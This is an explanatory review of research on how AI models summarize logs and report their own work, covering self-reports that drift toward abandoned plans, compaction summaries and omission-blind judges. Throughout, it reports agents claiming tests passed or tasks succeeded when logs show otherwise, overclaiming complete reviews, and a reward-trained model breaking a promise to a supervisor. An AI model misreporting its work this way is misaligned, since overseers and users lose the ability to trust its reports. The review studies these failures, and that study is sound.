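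Other filters use each message's severity level. *Log severity levels matter* (2021) combines definitions from several sources into six levels: Trace, Debug, Info, Warn, Error and Fatal. Info describes events that show a program progressing as expected, while Warn and Error describe unexpected events. Programmers usually choose the level when they write the message, so it reflects what they thought would happen. *Towards a Taxonomy of Software Log Smells* (2024) lists missing and incorrect levels as logging defects because a filter that relies on levels can overlook important events.

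Line 212 would most likely be logged at level Info, which would be correct, because reporting the row counts at the end of an import is a normal event, whatever the counts are. A programmer who had foreseen the loss could have made the program compare the counts and log a warning, but then the failure would not have been silent. A filter that selects only error signals therefore removes silent failures.

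The filter can also leave misleading evidence. A search for "error" would keep a closing message such as "Import finished with 0 errors" and remove line 212. If the model then writes "Every step finished without an error", its summary matches the text it received. A better model or prompt would not reveal the missing customers, because neither count is in that text.

Comparing the log with earlier successful runs, as *LogSage* does, might keep line 212, depending on how the comparison treats numbers. Row counts change from run to run, so a comparison of the exact text would select the line every time, whether or not rows were missing. Many systems first split each message into a fixed template and its variable values (log parsing). If the system then compares only the templates, line 212 looks the same as in a healthy import.

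Selecting error lines suits these two systems because they start work after engineers know that something has failed, and error messages are a good place to look for the cause. The same selection is much riskier as the first step in summarizing an ordinary run, because nobody yet knows whether the run went wrong.

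## Do agents' reports of their own work lean towards the plan?

A coding agent often states a plan before it starts work. If its report later matches that plan more closely than it matches the log, the report is one form of the expected story. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans with their logs and self-reports, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers with 355,942 tool calls.

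Prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly. The researchers therefore sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organizing the work, and other. Fixed rules did the sorting, after a small language model had picked the planned steps and claims out of the agents' prose. Each session then consisted of three sequences of types, which they compared with three measures:

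divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

omission = 1 − logged actions that some claim refers to / all logged actions

repair index = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of types that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none of them. The repair index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

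### A worked example

In an invented session, an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit a script and run the tests. Instead, it reads two files, edits the script, reads a third file and edits the script again. It never runs the tests, but it reports, "I updated the script and ran the tests."

| Record | Sequence |
| --- | --- |
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, read, write |
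| Report | write, execute |

The plan and log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The claim about the script matches one of the five logged actions and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Both types in the report occur in the plan in the same order, but only one occurs in the log, so the repair index is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5.

If the agent had instead written "I edited the script, checked another file and edited the script again," the index would be (2 − 3)/3, or −0.33, because the log contains the whole sequence "write, read, write" and the plan contains only the "read, write" part of it.

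### Why a short report leaves out most of the log

On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The figure is low mostly because reports are much shorter than sessions. The scoring matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as one. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report of that length could cover at most 6.8% of such a session, even if it described the work perfectly.

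Omitting something is a fault only when it matters to the reader, but this measure weights every action equally. A report on the customer import could mention the shortfall at line 212 and still score above 0.9 for omission.

According to the paper's abstract, omission did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. The results section, however, reports that omission was 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, which is too small a difference to be useful as a warning sign.

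### Reports drift towards abandoned plans

In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. The median repair index was zero, and the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions. But the index was higher in sessions that departed further from the plan. In a regression, it was 0.771 higher for a fully abandoned plan than for a fully followed one (95% confidence interval 0.648 to 0.895). Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences reduced this difference only to 0.731. The Spearman correlation between departure from the plan and the index, which measures how well their rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.548.

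Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the index can't be positive. More generally,

repair index ≤ divergence × length of plan / length of report

In the worked example the limit is 0.33 × 3/2, or 0.5, which is what the report scored. The index can therefore rise further when the agent departs from its plan, whatever the agent writes, and controlling for length doesn't remove this effect. Comparing each report with a plan from another session would show how much of the slope comes from the arithmetic. The formulas don't force any report to have a positive index, though, so the 38.7% that do are harder to dismiss. Those reports imply a sequence of work that fits the plan better than what the agent did.

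On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when an agent had departed far from its plan, so departing from a plan was not itself a sign of poor work. An agent that reads the code and finds a better approach should abandon its plan, but a report that still describes the old plan is misleading.

The measures would also miss a false report of the customer import, because they can detect reports of steps that never happened but not false accounts of what a step achieved. The agent carried out all three steps of its plan, so a report that falsely claims all 48,210 records arrived would contain the same types in the same order as both the plan and the log, and its repair index would be zero.

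### Tests that never ran

The researchers checked some claims by hand and found several that the logs did not support. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed no test being run. The log held twelve actions that read files or ran commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the local copy. A third announced a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) by number, but its log contained no command to create one.

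These claims fit the expected story well, since a coding job usually ends with passing tests and a push. When the log doesn't show the command behind a claim, it gives the reader no reason to believe the claim. The claim could still be true, because the agent could have learned the result some other way, for example from an earlier session.

The study can't establish how common such claims are, because the check on that measurement failed. Rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the rest. The researchers then judged 99 of the model's cases without seeing its verdicts.

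| | Model: log supports the claim | Model: log does not support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human: log supports the claim | 29 | 7 |
| Human: log does not support it | 37 | 26 |

The model and the human coder agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each labelled claims "supported", they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Kappa is (0.556 − 0.455)/(1 − 0.455), or 0.185, which is far too low to rely on. Most disagreements favoured the agent, with the model accepting 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected.

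This means the study's figure of 35.3% for unsupported claims can't serve as an estimate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat it as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. They chose the human coder's sample to cover each kind of verdict rather than to represent all claims, so the coder's rate of 63 of 99 can't replace it. The omission figure is safer, because a lenient judge would mostly credit reports with covering more actions than they did. The repair index doesn't use these verdicts. It relies on extracting plans, which passed its check, and on extracting claims, for which the paper describes no separate check.

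### How often agents claim success after failing

A false success is easier to count when a program can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani used 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, such as "your refund has been processed" or "I'm unable to". Human review confirmed 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels.

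| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest about failing | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The paper's figures vary slightly. Its results section gives 48% for retail, and its introduction gives a range of 44–52% for airline and retail that doesn't match the table. All these percentages are shares of failures. Of all 9,876 runs, 616 (6.2%) were false successes.

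In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether the phone works, so a false claim is easier to expose. That may be why false success was rare there, but telecom differs from the other two settings in many ways and supplied only 15 cases. The wording rules may also have missed some false successes, because they include terms for refunds and reservations but none for a restored phone connection. Even if every unclear telecom case were a false success, the share would be only 21%.

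Advani also studied AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email, shopping and payments. Some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a message. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents recorded "success" in 75.8%. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded a failure, and the models were old ones such as GPT-4o. According to the paper's counts, 1,425 of the 2,014 runs that the two designs recorded as "success" had failed, as had every run they recorded as "fail".

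More recent models make similar claims even when nothing is broken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of 100 to 519 files that fitted within each model's input limit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates wouldn't apply to short jobs.

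When agents falsely reported that a review was complete, they missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file. They missed even more, 76.8%, when they disclosed a gap, but the disclosure at least gave the reader a reason to look further.

Developers notice some misreporting in everyday use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although objections became less frequent overall. The count excludes false reports that developers believed. Some of the sessions come from a collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used.

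### Model judges believe confident reports

One safeguard is to have a second model read the run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani measured how well this works with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Suppose a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

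On tau2-bench, the best score from any of five judges with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Its score fell to 0.576 when the message was included. Removing the message raised the scores of four of the five judges, which suggests that the self-report misled them. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not raise the best score.

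Three of the judges also rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent ended with confident wording than when it admitted failure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same leniency in their model on a different kind of task.

Advani reports an even lower best score of 0.537 on AppWorld, but that result is much weaker evidence against judges. The test compared false successes with admitted failures, and the judge had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always "no", so a judge that recognized every failure could easily score about 0.5.

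The tau2-bench runs did contain useful signs of false success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, though its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Giving the judge the relevant facts may help more than using a stronger model. Smyth and colleagues computed which files each agent had opened and gave their judge the list, so it only had to compare the agent's report with that list.

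### Unnoticed, concealed or rewarded

A false report has at least three possible explanations. The agent may not have noticed that anything went wrong, it may have noticed and reported the plan anyway, or its training may have rewarded claims of success. An agent's behaviour alone often fits more than one of these explanations. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in simulated physical environments, found agents that reported success before making any progress. They might have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task.

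Several results support the idea that agents don't notice faults. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under a typical deployment prompt, never gave a false account when the tool signalled an error. When the tool's status was "ok" but the value was unusable, it gave one in 3.5 to 45.3% of cases, depending on what was wrong with the value. Some of these false accounts passed on the damaged value as the answer. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after researchers altered its inputs. In 27 of them, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. As in other tests of fault detection, it might have noticed a problem without writing it down.

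Smyth and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles reporting the expected story instead of what a log shows. They gave a model a single file containing a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, textbook form and then wrote that it had checked every line. The model apparently recognized a familiar argument and described it instead of the one in the file.

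Other agents misreport failures that they could hardly have missed. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, disabled the tools an agent needed to read a file and had them return error messages. Kimi K2 then answered without mentioning the failure in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of the 11 models, at 27.5%. In one run in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

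Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict Gemini 2.5 Flash's perfect record with signalled errors. Gemini had to supply an exact value, such as an account balance, that only the tool could provide. The agents in Guo and colleagues' tests could often guess a plausible answer from general knowledge, and some had to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which left little room to mention an error.

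An agent can also receive an error message without knowing about the failure when it writes its report. *DecepEval* (2026) counts a false report as deception only if the agent had received information that contradicts it, which sensibly excludes agents that never had the information. But the agent in the customer import had received line 212, so the rule could class its false report as deception even if it had misread the line.

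The evidence on rewards comes mainly from OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of the model from different points in a training run without safety training. They further trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader scoring the model's work rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

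The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying reports. Training had evidently made this model's honesty depend more on what it had learned would be rewarded. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and neither task required an ordinary summary of completed work.

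The other two explanations can also involve reward. If graders see only the final message, training may favour agents that hide failures, but it may equally favour agents that don't look for them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such rewards contributed to the false claims they measured, but they did not test this.

The explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose an agent has reported that it imported all 48,210 customer records. The table shows how each change to the situation would probably affect that report.

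| Explanation | A warning appears beside line 212 | Someone neutrally asks how many rows the import wrote | The agent believes that graders reward honest reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It did not notice the gap | The report mentions the gap | It answers 48,210 | Little change |
| It noticed but reported the plan | Little change | It answers 31,904 | Little change |
| It noticed but learned that claiming success pays | Little change | It answers 31,904 | The report mentions the gap |

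The neutral question, borrowed from the MASK benchmark, may prompt the agent to reread the log and find the right number for the first time, so evidence from before the report is stronger. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it could not guarantee the counts, but it still labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)". It then wrote in a separate report that it had not met the requirement.

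OpenAI had trained that model to write these separate reports, called confessions, and rewarded them only for honesty. On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in only 4.4% of cases. In most of those cases, it had not realized its mistake or the instructions were ambiguous. So a confession that reveals a problem missing from the main report suggests concealment, or at least carelessness, while a confession that repeats the error suggests that the model never noticed it.

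Records of finished sessions rarely show what caused an inaccurate report. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports in their collection. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that their data show neither intent nor the cause of the drift towards the plan. The stated plan may have influenced the report, much as models in question-answering tests tend to keep an answer they have already given. But a difficult task could also lead an agent both to abandon its plan and to write a poor report, without the plan affecting the report. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to keep the log the same, change only the plan that comes before it, and see whether the report changes.

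## What happens when later steps rely on a wrong summary?

Many summaries are read only by models. When an agent's history gets too long for its model, the software usually has a model condense the older part, and the agent continues from that summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary wrongly records the customer import as complete, the agent may then delete the old database.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it. Nothing in the agent's later steps revealed the error, because each step was consistent with the summary. In the paper's tests, about 90% of failures came instead from information the summary had left out.

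### From a malformed character to an industry crisis

Wu's study of one personal-assistant system covers 22 incidents between April and June 2026. In the most striking one, a nightly job was supposed to find interesting themes in about 290 notes:

1. A note contained a malformed character from a web page. The program that was preparing a request to a model crashed on it and left the request incomplete.
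2. The software that passes requests to models rejected this one with an HTTP 400 error, which means that the request was invalid.
3. A logging function printed the error to the same channel that carried the job's results, so the job saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a finding from the notes.
4. A second request asked a model to find themes across the saved findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although nothing had happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
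5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

This failure was obvious at step 2 but hidden at step 3, where the error message lost everything that marked it as an error. The model had to find themes in what were supposed to be findings. Error codes often appear in writing about service failures, so the model was likely to build a story about trouble at a well-known platform around them. An empty file would have given it less to work with. This explanation, which is largely Wu's, fits the case well, but it comes from reconstructing the incident, not from an experiment.

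One model invented a software release from a prompt that contained no errors. The prompt, for an evening digest, listed real research papers relevant to the user's project, with no explanation of why they were there. The model inferred that the project had been released and announced the release, giving a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log and a source label that it had made up.

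In a third case, the system saved a monitoring alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on their computer. Weeks later, Wu found that a similar setting was causing a different fault. The advice turned out to be partly right, but the model had no grounds for giving it.

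Wu counts a fourth case as fabrication, although a simple script wrote the text. When a model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written the review.

### How the failures came to light

The 22 incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The one that went unnoticed longest was a failing backup to an external disk. The operating system was blocking access to the disk, and it also blocked the tools that could have diagnosed the problem. Those tools returned empty output, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal.

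A person caught roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The automated tests missed nearly all the failures, partly by definition, since a failure they caught would not have been silent. Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator, who set aside half an hour a week just to read the output.

The most effective repair to the nightly job was a small change that sent error messages to a separate channel, so they could no longer end up among the results. Wu also removed alerts from the chat history, labelled the reliability of each source, and added instructions against invention to every prompt. Some of these instructions banned phrases quoted from earlier fabrications.

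In one affected job, the patterns these defences targeted, such as long causal chains and claims that something must "therefore" follow, became 53–92% less common. The number of claims labelled with the strength of their evidence rose from zero to about nine a day. These figures measure changes in how the model wrote, not how many of its remaining claims were false.

Wu also reviewed the system's automatic checks against 15 of the incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards were judged at least half effective against a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. For months, 67 of the older checks had run an empty piece of code and reported success, which was discovered only when a deliberate fault failed to set off an alarm.

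All of this comes from one system with one human operator. The operator classified the incidents with Claude, the model that helped build and run the system. They used no independent coders, and Claude drafted the paper under the operator's supervision. Readers can check the counts against public records, but the classifications and causal explanations depend more on the operator's and Claude's judgement. The study also can't include failures nobody has noticed.

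### Do summaries hide signs of failure?

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Complexity Trap* that summaries can keep agents going when they should give up. They ran coding agents on 500 real software problems in three conditions. In the first, the agent kept its full history. In the second, it kept its own reasoning and commands, but a placeholder replaced every tool output more than about ten turns old. In the third, a model summarized the older turns and left the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

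| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Older turns summarized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Summarizing and hiding gave similar results except for Gemini with reasoning, which solved five percentage points fewer problems with summaries. But two models took longer with summaries. Qwen3-Coder's runs were 13% longer than with hidden outputs and 15% longer than with the full history. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with hidden outputs and 50 with the full history. (The paper describes the difference between 52 and 44 as 15%, but it is closer to 18%.)

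Lindenbauer and colleagues infer from the longer runs that summaries mask failures. An agent that sees a long series of failed tests might stop, while one that reads a tidy list of completed and pending work might carry on. The length of the runs is only indirect evidence for this, however, and some of the paper's results don't fit it well.

Hiding old outputs also removes old error messages, yet it led to shorter runs than summarizing did. This objection isn't decisive, because the agent could still see its own earlier reasoning, which may have mentioned the errors. Gemini's runs with the full history are harder to explain, because that agent could see every error message and still ran almost as long as the one with summaries. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, hiding outputs, not summarizing, made runs 13% longer than they were with the full history.

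The researchers also tried a prompt that asked the summarizer to consider whether the agent was stuck or repeating itself. If the runs were long because the summaries left out signs of failure, this prompt should have shortened them. Instead the runs got even longer, and the agent didn't solve more problems. The critiques may also have given the agent new ideas to try, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

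An agent can also take longer because it has forgotten what it did. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, leaving agents with only a short fragment of their history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compares ways of shortening an agent's history on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna needed an average of 12.1 steps with its full history, 18.6 with summaries and 30.0 when the software dropped older history, so the longest runs had no summary that could give a false impression of progress.

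Agents may also fail to recognize that they have finished. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled an agent's next action at the final decision in AppWorld runs, giving it different versions of its history. The agent stopped in 44.6% of samples with the shortest summaries, compared with 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with only the most recent part.

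The same study gives the masking explanation some support. At matched points in a run, the researchers measured how far the agent's choices differed from those it made with its full history, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 when recent events followed an older summary word for word, 0.233 when a new summary included them, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarizing recent events removed about 60% of their influence on the agent's next action:

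(0.233 − 0.149) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.60

Recent events include failures, so a summary could well weaken their effect. But Min and colleagues could not distinguish summaries that omitted or distorted an event from accurate summaries that the agent used poorly; doing so requires reading the summaries.

### Reading the summaries themselves

Min and Chen studied 667 summaries written for AppWorld agents and traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of those runs, the agent was acting on a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs supported only 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

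In one run, the user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded a plan to send the friend the list of movies, so the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original instruction was still in the prompt, but the agent acted on the summary's version of it.

In the sections about future work, 67.7% of the to-do items and 86.1% of the entries about what the user still wanted were unsupported, meaning they had no source in tool outputs or earlier summaries. These percentages overstate the problem, because the researchers didn't count the user's instruction as a source, so an accurate restatement of the request could count as unsupported. In a separate check, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones.

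The 29 failures should also be compared with successful runs, since agents presumably follow their summaries in those too. Another reason for caution is that language models did the tracing. Removing the entries gives better evidence that they caused harm. When Min and Chen automatically deleted unsupported entries, the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. The share also rose in the three other combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points.

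Only 20.5% of unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary still contained about four because the summarizer kept writing new ones. Correcting one summary therefore doesn't keep unsupported plans and decisions out of later summaries.

Min and Chen's method deletes entries without a source, but they acknowledge that it keeps wrong conclusions drawn from real observations. It would therefore do little against a summary that explains away the missing customers.

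Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested twelve newer models as summarizers on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three initial attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through, replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long, and let the same agent continue. It then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so it may have failed some tasks only because it ran out of actions.

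GPT-5.6 Sol listed the information the agent needed at each stopping point, about 28 items per task, and checked the summaries against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. When an important fact was missing, unsuccessful agents were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries also presented an open hypothesis as settled in 56.7% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46.0% of those where it ran out of actions.

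An agent that treats a guess as a fact has less reason to check it, much as one that believes the import succeeded has less reason to compare row counts. But every run in this benchmark had originally succeeded, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a summary hides a failure.

### Stories that grow more conventional

Summaries can also pass from one model to another, and if one model drops a detail, the next can't recover it without seeing the log. Psychologists have studied the same process in people for almost a century. In 1932, Frederic Bartlett asked people to recall "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story they didn't know. According to *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, the participants rearranged events, left out parts that didn't fit their expectations, and added causes where they felt one was missing. The same changes occurred when each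 person retold the previous person's version. A model also adds a cause when it attributes the missing customers to duplicate removal.

One theory, set out in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021), is that each retelling combines what the person received with what they already expected. In a simple version, each person gives a weight w to what they received and the rest to a shared prior. After n retellings,

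result = prior + wⁿ × (original − prior)

Suppose the first message is that 66% of customer records arrived, everyone expects 100%, and each retelling gives the previous figure a weight w of 0.8 and the expected figure the remaining 0.2. After ten retellings, the figure is about 96%. Unlike a person recalling a story, a language model has the previous version in its input and can copy a number exactly, so the greater risk may be that it leaves the number out.

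Unusual details don't always disappear when people retell stories. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports that retold stories stayed about as surprising as the originals, even when facts changed. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which, for the first two retellings, people still passed on details that contradicted gender stereotypes.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested chains of language models in 2023. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) summarizes their result as human-like biases involving gender stereotypes and positive, social and threatening information. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied repeated translation, found that small changes in wording and fact can build up over a chain.

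The most detailed experiment is in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026). They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a library renovation and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each new copy of the model saw only the previous message. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The model mostly deleted details and didn't replace them with invented ones.

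The city's name always survived, and quantities and sums of money usually did. Percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly, and half of the expressions of doubt were gone after one step. So a figure such as "31,904 rows written" might last longer than the warning that the log doesn't account for the rest. This part of the study used only one article and one model, and the instruction to share only the important parts encouraged the model to leave details out.

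A second test, by Ghafouri and Ferrara, is closer to Bartlett's finding. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a 10-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The tentative versions became more confident, and the most assertive ones became less so. As summaries pass from model to model, a strong warning about missing records might therefore become milder, and a cautious guess that duplicates explain the gap might become firmer.

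The researchers also showed people either original texts or versions retold over 100 steps. Readers found the retold versions more credible and polished but remembered fewer of the facts.

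## How can one test whether a summary follows the log or the expectation?

A summary alone doesn't show whether the model took it from the log or guessed it. Suppose 95 of a company's 100 nightly imports go well. A model that writes "All records arrived" every night without opening a log will be right 95 times. A model that reads every log carefully can do better only on the other five, so a test on ordinary logs will barely distinguish the two models.

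Checking each claim in a summary against the source can catch false claims, but a summary that leaves out the row counts will still pass.

### How well checkers find errors

In 2024, even false claims were hard to catch automatically. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic checkers on 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. None exceeded 70% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches.

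Human readers missed errors too. Three hired annotators judged every sentence and agreed almost perfectly, and by their labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. The researchers then read the summaries themselves, and had other workers check possible errors suggested by GPT-4. After combining the genuine errors from all three methods, they counted only 37.5% of the summaries as faithful. In one summary, a man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story his husband insults her. Only the workers with GPT-4's suggestions caught this. Close agreement between annotators therefore doesn't prove that they found every error, since they may all miss the same one.

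Stories are also open to interpretation in a way that row counts in a log rarely are. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) later labelled the ambiguous and subjective claims in this collection.

Checkers have since improved at finding false claims, even in long texts. *LongNovel* (2026) tests them on summaries of novels and book chapters, with sources of up to about 100,000 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 83% (95% confidence interval 75 to 90%), GPT-5.2-chat 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%. However, the benchmark's eight kinds of error are all false statements, such as a wrong number or an invented event, and do not include omissions.

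Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested both kinds of error on 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had a clean note and one in which the researchers had removed, added or altered a fact. They tried eight designs for a model judge, which read the transcript of the consultation and scored the note. For additions and alterations, the judges scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50 to 63%, and chance is 50%.

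In practice a judge sees only one note, without the matching version to compare it with. One judge design flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 31.8% of the clean notes. Doctors may not share this difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, although they missed most of both.

Models struggle to detect omissions even when they can see the original text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly listed items. When the researchers instead inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems, the three models they tried found nearly all of them. Models also detected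 omissions considerably better when a marker showed where each line had been removed. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with omissions because a gap gives their attention mechanism nothing to attend to. Models have improved since 2025, but Fox and colleagues' results suggest that the problem remained a year later.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the clean notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

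### Making the pairs of logs

A tester who plants the anomaly already knows which fact to look for. Khatib and colleagues tested code summaries this way, by changing a program and checking whether its description changed. The same method works for logs:

1. Take the log of a run that went well and check that its invariants hold. This is the clean version.
2. Change one entry so that the outcome is wrong but nothing signals an error. This is the silent version.
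3. Make a loud version with the same wrong outcome and an error message.
4. Write two requests of similar length. One is neutral, such as "Summarize this log for the morning meeting." The other leads the model to expect success, such as "Last night's import went well. Summarize this log."
5. Have the model summarize each version with each request, starting a fresh session every time. This gives six summaries per log.
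6. Repeat this with many different logs.

For the customer import, the three versions of line 212 could look like this:

| Version | Line 212 |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | `INFO import completed: read 48210, wrote 48210` |
| Silent | `INFO import completed: read 48210, wrote 31904` |
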